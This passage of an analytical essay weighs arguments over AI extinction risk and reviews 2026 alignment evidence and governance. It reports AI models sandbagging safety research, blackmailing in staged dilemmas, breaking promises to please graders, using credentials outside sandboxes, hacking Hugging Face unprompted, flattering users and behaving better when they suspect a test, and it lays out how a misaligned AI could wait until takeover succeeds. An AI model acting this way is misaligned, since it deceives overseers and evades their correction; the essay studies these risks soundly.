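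LeCun's confidence also depends on his forecast that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He therefore sees no great danger in their lacking the guardrails he has in mind, which are meant for a new kind of system he is trying to build. He told Thompson that language models have no real objectives apart from the prompt, which specifies them only weakly, and he conceded that designing the guardrails is "not a solved problem". The history of the jet engine doesn't help predict which kind of AI will reach human-level intelligence first, and if descendants of language models do, engineers will have to make them safe by other means.

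### The attempt that has to succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to run tests, but argue that no test can reproduce the situation that matters. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes AI that correctly believes it has no realistic option of killing everyone from AI that correctly believes it has one. Makers can safely test AI only while it lacks that option, but they need to know how it will behave once it has the option.

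The supplement illustrates this with a co-worker named Bob, whom somebody proposes as dictator of the country. To be careful, his colleagues first make him mock dictator of a town, and he behaves well. This is weak evidence of how he would use real power, because a mock dictator has nothing worth seizing, and Bob would have behaved just as well if he were only waiting for the real position.

In AI's case, the argument is that some AI will eventually be able to take over if it tries. A badly aligned AI would gain from a successful attempt but usually lose from a failed one, because its makers would shut it down or retrain it. If it is clever enough to see this, it will behave well until it can win, and until then its makers cannot tell it from a well-aligned AI by its behavior. So the first AI able to take over must already be safe, and its makers have to rely on methods that nobody has tried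 on an AI with that ability.

Smooth progress doesn't solve this problem. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, compares the situation to a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army never grows suddenly, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup, and until then the general was loyal only under conditions where a coup would have failed. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms makes a comparison with deflecting an asteroid. Engineers would know a lot from earlier space flights but would still have only one attempt. Weaker AI gives people practice on related and probably easier problems. Harms thinks this practice is worth having and would like much more time for it, as long as it doesn't make anyone feel safer than they are.

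This weakens LeCun's joke considerably. A jet on a test flight flies through the same air as a jet full of passengers, so engineers can learn what they need to know from the test. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI has no equivalent of the test flight, however many versions come out.

A commenter on LessWrong used invented numbers to show how a steady rise in an AI's chance of taking over could end in a sudden attempt. Suppose the chance rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI will try once it puts its chance at 23 per cent. Its makers see 22 days of good behaviour and then an attempt. If they convince the AI that its chances are five points better than they are, it tries on day 18, with a real chance of 18 per cent. The makers will probably stop it and can study what happened, but they have run an 18 per cent risk of losing everything. If the AI waits until it is 99 per cent sure,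 the same trick brings the attempt forward only to a real chance of 94 per cent. In practice the makers would know neither the AI's threshold nor its estimate. The commenter's model suggests that a great deal depends on how patient a badly aligned AI would be, since one that tried at a 1 per cent chance would give plenty of warning.

### Many small failures or a single large one

The commenter was writing in a long argument under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a post by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI. Barak's main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares see sharp lines where reality is continuous. AI passes human level in different skills at different times, so he sees no single moment that divides before from after. People also get stronger as they use AI for defence and for research on controlling AI. If alignment fails, Barak expects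 a series of increasingly large accidents long before anything kills everyone. People might explain these accidents away and the outcome might still be bad, but they would then have "had many shots and missed them all".

Yudkowsky answered that people can observe and learn from some failures, but not from one that "kills the observer". Even if AI advances gradually, methods still have to work once that kind of failure is possible.

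Barak replied that researchers never have to make that leap all at once. They have already dealt with problems A₁ to Aₙ and need their methods to work on the next one, Aₙ₊₁. By watching which methods keep working as models grow, they learn which ones to trust. But METR's more recent figures imply larger steps than Barak assumed. He assumed that the length of tasks AI can do quadruples every year, which means it would double in six months. The newer figures imply tenfold yearly growth, which means it would about triple in that time.

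Barak also discussed the story of Bob, arguing that there would be many Bobs, starting as interns and rising to manager, mayor and governor, and that each would do real work with real consequences. For the story to end badly without warning, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Companies also run many copies of each model, which would make a slip more likely if the copies behaved independently. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing its intentions, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. But the copies have the same internal numbers, so whatever leads one to hide its intentions probably leads the others to do the same.

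Another participant made the objection more precise, using "schemer" to mean an AI that pursues aims it hides from its makers. The participant supposed that schemers above some level of ability X can reliably avoid detection, that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level Y, and that schemers don't mind whether they or their successors take over. Researchers could then study only schemers below X, and would have to hope that their findings hold all the way up to Y. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the hardest cases to study, but still thought that today's models could teach researchers something, even if the lesson was that the problem gets worse with scale.

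One of the people who wrote *AI 2027* accepted that progress would be continuous but expected it to be too fast to give people a chance to correct mistakes. He doubted that one AI would seize its company's data centre and be caught and shut down before another succeeded. Barak conceded that a world where a single company led and used its best models only internally would be risky. He instead expects several companies to release models rapidly, so that problems show up in ordinary use. Companies partly do this now, although they also keep stronger models to themselves.

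The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Barak thinks that today's alignment methods won't be good enough for superintelligence and that researchers need new ones. Yudkowsky and his allies think that work on weaker models has some value. They disagree about whether a badly aligned AI would reveal itself in time for people to correct it. Barak seems right that models only just able to conceal anything are unlikely to do it flawlessly. The harder case is the stretch between X and Y, which nobody has evidence about yet.

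The philosopher William MacAskill argues that humans can use AI to help them align a superintelligence. They first have to align or control an AI slightly below human level, then use it to help with the next one, and so on. MacAskill accepts that this work might not be enough, but asks how anyone can be so sure it will fail when it will include vast amounts of AI labour. Bensinger replied that AI weak enough to trust will be stumped or confidently wrong, while AI clever enough to solve the problem may see that solving it is against its interests. He compared the gradual route to a 200-foot cliff and the sudden one to a 2,000-foot cliff, where the lower cliff is an improvement but a fall from it is still deadly.

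MacAskill has the stronger argument about certainty, because Bensinger lists ways the plan could fail without showing that at least one of them must happen. But a series of handovers can be risky even if each one is likely to go well. If each of ten handovers has a 95 per cent chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is about 60 per cent. If each has a 99 per cent chance, it is about 90 per cent. MacAskill's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is not a case for carrying on as usual, since he has put the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 1 and 10 per cent and wants to slow down the most dangerous period.

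### Where the experts part ways

People on both sides often suspect their opponents of having strange values or not knowing the facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this on the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers. They used AI models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them, including some the guest had left unsaid. Two models did each step separately, and a third combined their answers. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

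The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Matching every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one gives 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after excluding those in which both came from the same person. In 82.0 per cent of these pairs, the models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The share was 36.9 per cent for conclusions about jobs and 25.7 per cent for conclusions about human relationships. So the guests do contradict each other about existential risk and aren't just talking about different things. The percentage does not measure how many experts are on each side, because guests who supplied more conclusions appear in more pairs.

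Koçak and colleagues then looked for the root of each conflict, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others. Claims about cause and effect made up 40.1 per cent of the roots but 28.6 per cent of the premises, and forecasts made up 25.7 per cent of the roots but 10.7 per cent of the premises. Claims about current facts were less common among the roots (19.0 per cent) than among the premises (38.6 per cent). Values were also a minor source of conflict.

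One of the pairs they examine in detail is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Yampolskiy argues that to guarantee safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a century or more, even as it modified itself. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about the present state of the technology. They disagree about whether abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects a large population of good AI systems to keep the bad ones in check, just as countermeasures have followed earlier inventions. Yampolskiy says there is no second chance after an existential disaster.

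The disagreement over speed is about whether makers have time to find and repair faults, and the one over recovery is about whether some model does irreversible harm first. Koçak and colleagues point out that accumulating evidence can narrow disagreements about forecasts. That should work for speed, but it works less well for recovery because people can observe only the failures they survived.

### The record of 2026

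The events of 2026 bear on all four premises, and the results are mixed.

A serious fault can appear in a new model even if it was nearly absent from the previous one. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was described as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference, so even thorough testing of that model would have given OpenAI almost nothing to repair. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

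Barak could fairly reply that a new fault need not be fatal. This one appeared in a model that people could study and correct. It was also less sinister than it might seem, because the drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The fault is still awkward for MacAskill's plan, because people who rely on each AI to help make the next one safe need to know when it is holding back.

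OpenAI did notice, but mainly because its staff saw the model abandoning solutions that worked; the automatic monitors mostly missed it. Barak argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detecting problems matters more than preventing them, which makes this miss more serious than the behaviour itself. Detection went better in September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release, despite commercial pressure to release it. According to Reuters, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Nobody could hold back an alien fleet and send a later version instead. The episode also shows that a new version can be less well aligned than its makers hoped.

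Tests are becoming harder to trust, however, because models increasingly recognise them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a thought may not change a model's behaviour. But suppose a model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and badly in 3 per cent of other cases. If it suspected 96 tests out of 100, its makers would need to run more than 800 to expect one instance of bad behaviour. In real use, where it had less reason for suspicion, the same fault could turn up about once in every 33 tasks.

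Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment that is supposed to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5 had used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. The newer version is also better at finding software bugs. If the scores reflect what the model would do outside the test, Anthropic corrected a serious fault without making the model less capable. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Some of the improvement may come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test, and the published figures are not enough to tell how much.

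Even if the 3.1 per cent figure is accurate, it would not satisfy the critics. When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change his opponents' expectations, one of them asked for failure rates near zero on tasks that models can already do. The critic thought that anyone who expects repairs to hold for superintelligence should first be able to make them hold now. That standard is demanding for a consumer product, and car makers don't meet it, but it is more reasonable for a model that might act thousands of times a day. A 3.1 per cent rate would mean 31 violations in every 1,000 situations of the tested kind. The drop from 39 per cent is still evidence that makers can correct a fault they know about, but comparing neighbouring versions gives little evidence of whether the repair would carry over to much stronger models.

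The year's failures outside the laboratory were all recoverable. In July, OpenAI's agents, without anyone directing them to, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. LeCun called them totally preventable, saying that the agents had done what people asked and that the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. He added that many AI companies don't understand cybersecurity, a complaint an OpenAI safety researcher had also made that week.

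LeCun may well be right about the cause, but that is not very reassuring, because his comparison with jets assumes competent engineers who learn from each failure, whereas here he describes companies that got a basic precaution wrong. The incident fits Barak's forecast better. It was a real, public failure, far smaller than a catastrophe, and it gave every AI company a reason to check its sandboxes. If Barak is right, more failures will follow, and their size will indicate whether the companies are keeping up.

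Makers also cannot correct models they no longer control. LeCun has long argued for open weights, the publication of a model's internal numbers so that anyone with suitable computers can run and alter it. He believes that models, like other open software, become safer when more people examine them. That may help people find faults, but once they have downloaded the numbers, the maker cannot withdraw the old version, even after publishing a repaired one.

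## What makers can and cannot choose through training

Nobody on Earth chooses an alien's motives, but the makers of an AI model choose the text it learns from, the graders that score it, the principles it should follow and the tests it has to pass before release. These choices affect its behaviour a great deal without guaranteeing the behaviour the makers wanted.

Makers specify a behaviour when they ask for it, for instance by writing it into the model's principles or rewarding it on purpose. They foresee a behaviour when they expect it as a side effect and go ahead anyway. They merely cause it when their training produces something nobody asked for or expected. A doctor who prescribes a pill for high blood pressure specifies lower pressure, foresees the dry cough listed in the leaflet, and merely causes a rash that nobody has reported before. Once the leaflet lists the rash, the next doctor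 foresees it, so an effect can go from merely caused to foreseen as people learn more.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these has happened. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Lawfare that this is partly why the company publishes its principles. If a model does something the principles forbid, people can tell that Anthropic didn't intend it, though not whether Anthropic expected it.

### Where the choices enter

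Makers first choose the training data. At a conference in New York in May 2026, Hinton argued for more care in this choice, asking whether anyone would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). A company can filter out whole categories of text, such as instructions for making nerve agents. But pretraining, the first stage of training, uses far more text than any staff could read, so nobody knows everything a model will learn from what remains.

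To predict text well, the model has to learn how characters of many kinds behave, including fictional AIs. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this largely explains the staged blackmail cases that worried Hinton. They hypothesize that Anthropic's model Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic never specified blackmail, but it chose training text that probably included plenty of science fiction about AIs behaving badly.

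OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next stages of training for the models in ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers that people or existing models have written. Makers can specify behaviour most directly at this stage because they can show what they want, but their examples cover only a tiny share of the situations the model will meet. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers receive scores.

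Some of those scores come from human ratings. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. It can grade millions of answers that nobody reads, but it passes on its mistakes. When Kutasov and colleagues used a preference model to select examples of an AI resisting temptation, the examples worked less well than those selected by another AI model. They suspect the preference model did not capture good conduct well in such situations.

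Other scores come from tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. The program usually checks only the result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which an AI playing a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right. Its makers had specified that it should collect the coin, but their training caused it to run right, and they couldn't have seen the difference until somebody moved the coin.

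Written principles have to go through the same stages. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants the model to have. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls this document a crucial part of training, though *Claude’s Constitution* itself concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. To turn the text into training data, Kutasov and colleagues split it into sections and had Claude invent situations in which a user needs advice on a difficult problem. Claude drafted a reply to each, then rewrote it with the relevant section provided. Models trained on the rewritten replies misbehaved in about 1 per cent of tests, compared with 19 per cent for models trained on replies that had not been rewritten. Anthropic therefore specified the principles but let an earlier model judge much of how to apply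 them.

A constitution also leaves a lot open. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), a study of 300,000 conversations, notes that no document can anticipate every value that might emerge in millions of conversations a day. Each version of Claude reflects a slightly different approach to character training and many other fine-tuning decisions, so two models can follow the same constitution and still lean towards different values.

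Finally, makers choose what to test. Testing determines which side effects they know about when they decide whether to release a model, though it doesn't change the model by itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several reasonable choices can produce a behaviour that nobody wanted, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. The company rolled out an update to this model in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the update was meant to make the model more intuitive and helpful. Instead, the model became noticeably sycophantic, trying to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

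The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

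Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan, and the model can write an honest reply or a flattering one. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the prediction from users' thumbs ratings, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90 per cent of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.63. If it has 60 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever the thumbs ratings get more than a third of the weight. This can happen without anyone writing an instruction about flattery, even when both signals are sensible measures of quality.

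OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. The new model generally did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. However, none of the required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while and other teams were researching related problems. Expert testers didn't name sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed those impressions against the favourable results and released the model.

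By Sunday it was clear this had been a mistake. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

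OpenAI did not specify the sycophancy, since its own Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discourages it. Whether the company foresaw it is less clear. Staff knew about the general risk, but nobody seems to have predicted it for this update, which would mean OpenAI caused it without foreseeing it. Still, a company that already worried about flattery and then rewarded its model for users' approval had most of the information it needed to predict the result. OpenAI also chose to add that reward signal, leave sycophancy out of its tests and overrule its testers' doubts, so it would be misleading to describe the sycophancy as something the model simply developed on its own.

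The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also measured something users really wanted. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts that when OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, the protests made national news, and users begged the company not to kill "the only model that still feels human". These users were not defending the April update, which OpenAI had long since withdrawn. But their attachment suggests why a maker that measures quality by popularity can struggle to notice when a model has become too agreeable.

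### When training carries over

Makers can do better than this, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in staged dilemmas. Their tests gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of cases. The researchers then trained copies of it on different data (a token is a word or part of a word):

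| Additional training data | Amount | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI declines the unethical option in similar dilemmas | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

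In the advice data, the AI only advises a user who has a dilemma, whereas in the tests the AI itself has the dilemma and can act on it. Yet training on advice worked as well as training on close imitations of the tests, with a twenty-eighth of the data. Training on advice also did better in a broader audit, in which an AI model looks for misconduct in many situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. They think a model learns what to do in particular situations from examples of good conduct, but learns something it can apply elsewhere from reasons and descriptions of character. They say they don't fully understand why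 some of this works.

Makers also have some success with faults they can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten such faults to reduce, including deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods for each fault and repeatedly improved them using standard tests. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and still worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So if OpenAI had measured sycophancy before releasing its update, it would probably have had decent ways to reduce it.

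These results are good evidence that makers can influence behaviour well beyond their training examples. But most of the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues used small and medium-sized models. The reinforcement learning in their persistence test also targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. A commercial model also gets a great deal of reinforcement learning on programming and other tasks, where honesty may not affect the grade. Anthropic says researchers did not test whether the gains Chen and colleagues achieved would last through extensive training of that kind.

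### When it does not

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on dilemmas that closely resembled the tests improved scores on those tests but didn't reduce misconduct in separate audits. Anthropic had used this kind of data for two commercial models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which the company trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on data close to the tests can be risky, because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer.

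*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company, is less hopeful. Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May results, since Kutasov and colleagues were looking for the methods that carried over best and found some that barely did. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, after Anthropic had applied the better methods to several generations of models, so the problem evidently persists. The team now wants to predict how training will affect alignment, which would let makers foresee some of the behaviour they now merely cause.

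Reinforcement learning can also change what a model responds to. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the makers want, a reward-seeking model and one that follows its makers' intentions do the same things and get the same scores. To tell them apart, researchers have to set up cases where the grader rewards something other than what the makers want.

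The researchers did this by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of made-up articles and other documents. The first set described a grader that rewarded completing the task no matter what, and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The second set swapped these preferences. Putting this information in the prompt would have worked less well, because a capable model might not believe it or might recognise that it was being tested.

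Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that they needed for their task. Højmark and colleagues ran the experiment on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning. With the late snapshot, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. With an earlier snapshot, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, a gap of 16 points. More reinforcement learning had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well.

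A second set of experiments supports this reading. This time the documents said that the grader and another party preferred different coding styles, a morally unimportant choice. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the training run, though more on some tests than others. Its preferences between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the training had not just made the model more obedient to everybody. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also describes a late snapshot of the model that was asked for a random odd number. It answered 4 when a stray block of data suggested that a grader was rewarding even numbers.

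The snapshots came from a run without any safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI sold. The beliefs were also artificial, and the documents probably made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the early snapshot broke their promise less often than before they had read anything. The gap between copies is therefore more informative than any single rate. The result is worrying because the usual remedy, punishing the model for lying, may not work. A reward-seeking model may learn only that this grader rewards honesty, just as a driver can learn where the speed cameras are without driving more carefully elsewhere.

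Nobody specified this tendency, and for a long time companies may have caused it without choosing it. Højmark and colleagues have now measured it and expect it to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning, so a company that scales up without checking for it can hardly say it did not foresee the risk.

### Hinton's complaint about competition

Hinton argued in New York that people could still decide what kind of beings to make, but that competition between companies is determining this instead. He began with natural selection, which he said made humans loyal to their own group and often vicious to others because groups like that survived. Companies are now competing to build the smartest AI that can do the most things, and Hinton expects this to produce "things that aren't nice beings towards us". He said that someone who cared about the future of humanity would try many different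 approaches in the hope of finding better beings, while someone with stock options would simply go ahead and build a huge computer.

The comparison with evolution is imperfect because natural selection had no intentions, while companies can inspect a model and reject it. Hinton knows this, since his point is that people still have the choice. But his claim that nobody is putting much effort into making AI care about people is too strong. Anthropic has written a long constitution and studied how to train models on it, and OpenAI withdrew a popular update within days.

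Still, the evidence from training supports part of Hinton's case. Companies competing to build more capable models have a reason to do more reinforcement learning on tasks, the kind of training in which Højmark and colleagues saw grader-following increase. Competition for customers also favors models that seem nice. GPT-4o seemed extremely nice after the April update, and its first users liked it. Companies have good commercial reasons to remove faults that customers notice, but weaker ones to check whether a model behaves well only when it expects to be graded.

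The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody is creating beings. According to Lichtenberg, Marcus wrote that researchers are making "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings", and that a model can produce human-sounding sentences without experiencing anything. Lichtenberg concludes that much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about this.

That seems doubtful. Marcus's objection bears on whether people owe AI anything, and on whether it makes sense to hope that a model will care about them as a parent would. It matters much less to whether a model with access to a company's files will break a promise or send a threat. Marcus's phrase even fits Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail, which is that the model was continuing a story. The victim of a threat has the same problem whether a being or a piece of interactive fiction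 sent it. Even if Marcus is right, makers have to worry about the conduct they are producing, though they might describe their aim as reliable behaviour instead of kindness.

### Influence short of control

The value of partial influence depends mainly on whether people can recover from the failures that remain. If training cuts the rate at which a model gives bad advice by two-thirds, the model does roughly two-thirds less harm. People could not reduce harm this way with an alien fleet whose character was already fixed.

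Training helps less with a failure that needs to happen only once to be disastrous. Suppose a model has 1,000 opportunities to do something irreversible and takes each with an independent probability of 1 per cent. It will almost certainly do so at least once. If better training cuts the probability to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster is still about 63 per cent. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, makers would have to cut the original rate about a thousandfold. None of the experiments above measured such low rates.

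In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) says makers have to control an AI's motives well enough to prevent rogue behaviour even on "dangerous inputs", meaning situations where it could succeed. The first step of his plan is to make sure the AI follows instructions on safe inputs. That good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous inputs, and the evidence on how well training carries over is mixed. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

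Training gives makers only partial influence over a model, and overestimating that influence can add to the danger. A company that has trained a model to pass every test may give it more access than it would give a model it knew to be unreliable, whereas people would be suspicious of an alien. If the model passes because it has learned to recognise when it is being tested, the company would be safer with one that misbehaves in 3 per cent of known situations and is restricted accordingly.

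Makers have choices that don't depend on how well training carries over. They can give a model less access, delay its release or put off training a more capable one. OpenAI couldn't be sure what its reward signals would do to GPT-4o, but it could have listened to its testers and held back the update.

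## Identifiable makers: responsibility, control points and incentives

An AI company can hold back its model, and outsiders can sometimes make it do so because they know who and where it is. OpenAI, for example, has offices in San Francisco and investors who want a return, and governments can give it orders. No one could take an alien fleet to court or make it hand over safety records.

Responsibility means having to answer for the harm a model does, usually by paying for it. A control point is a place in the making or use of a model where someone can stop or change it. An incentive is whatever the makers gain by carrying on. Responsibility and control points give people some control over AI that they would not have over an alien invader, but incentives give the makers reasons to evade that control.

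### Answering for harm

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General describes Altman as a California resident who personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored safety warnings and put children at risk, and wants Altman held personally liable, according to *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The parents of a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose have also sued. They want damages and a court order halting OpenAI's health product until an independent party has evaluated it.

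These are allegations, but the prospect of such cases gives a company a reason to prevent harm. That reason weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion can release a model that will earn it $50 billion but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, four times the profit, so the release is a bad bet for the world. But the firm can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion and its shareholders should favour the release.

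Insurance normally narrows this gap, since insurers charge more for greater risks. But Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a November filing that a catastrophic incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Four nonprofit groups cite the filing in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Lawsuits would also be impossible after the worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to bring them.

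Courts are also slow. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024, claiming it had abandoned its founding mission as a nonprofit. Almost two years later, the court dismissed his claims because he had brought them too late, without deciding whether Sam Altman had misled him. If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling at the rate METR reported in November 2026, it would grow about fiftyfold during a case that long.

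### Stopping a model that is already on sale

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a control point can work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version for vetted partners. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It disabled both models for all customers the same day.

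Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the researchers' method had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change.

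An official letter led to hundreds of millions of people losing access to a model within hours. It did not stop Anthropic's American staff from training the next one, and it did not affect rival models that could find the same flaws. Whoever holds a control point can stop a model, but also has to know when to do so. If Anthropic was right about the evidence, the government used a very strong power for a weak reason.

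### Chips and computing power

Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent, according to the first report of a United Nations scientific panel of 40 experts, cited in The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026). Two governments could therefore, in principle, restrict roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most capable systems, whereas people facing an alien fleet would have no such control over its fuel supply.

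But the concentration does not compel anyone to act. The two governments would have to choose to, and each would want to know that the other was doing the same. The panel can only assess evidence, not set rules. Other countries cannot gain a share of the control just by building data centres. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, points out that a domestic firm may still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models.

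Computing power is also a less reliable measure of danger than it used to be. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, a threshold used in California's law, and that many had taken far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, these included models that advanced the frontier.

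### What the laws require

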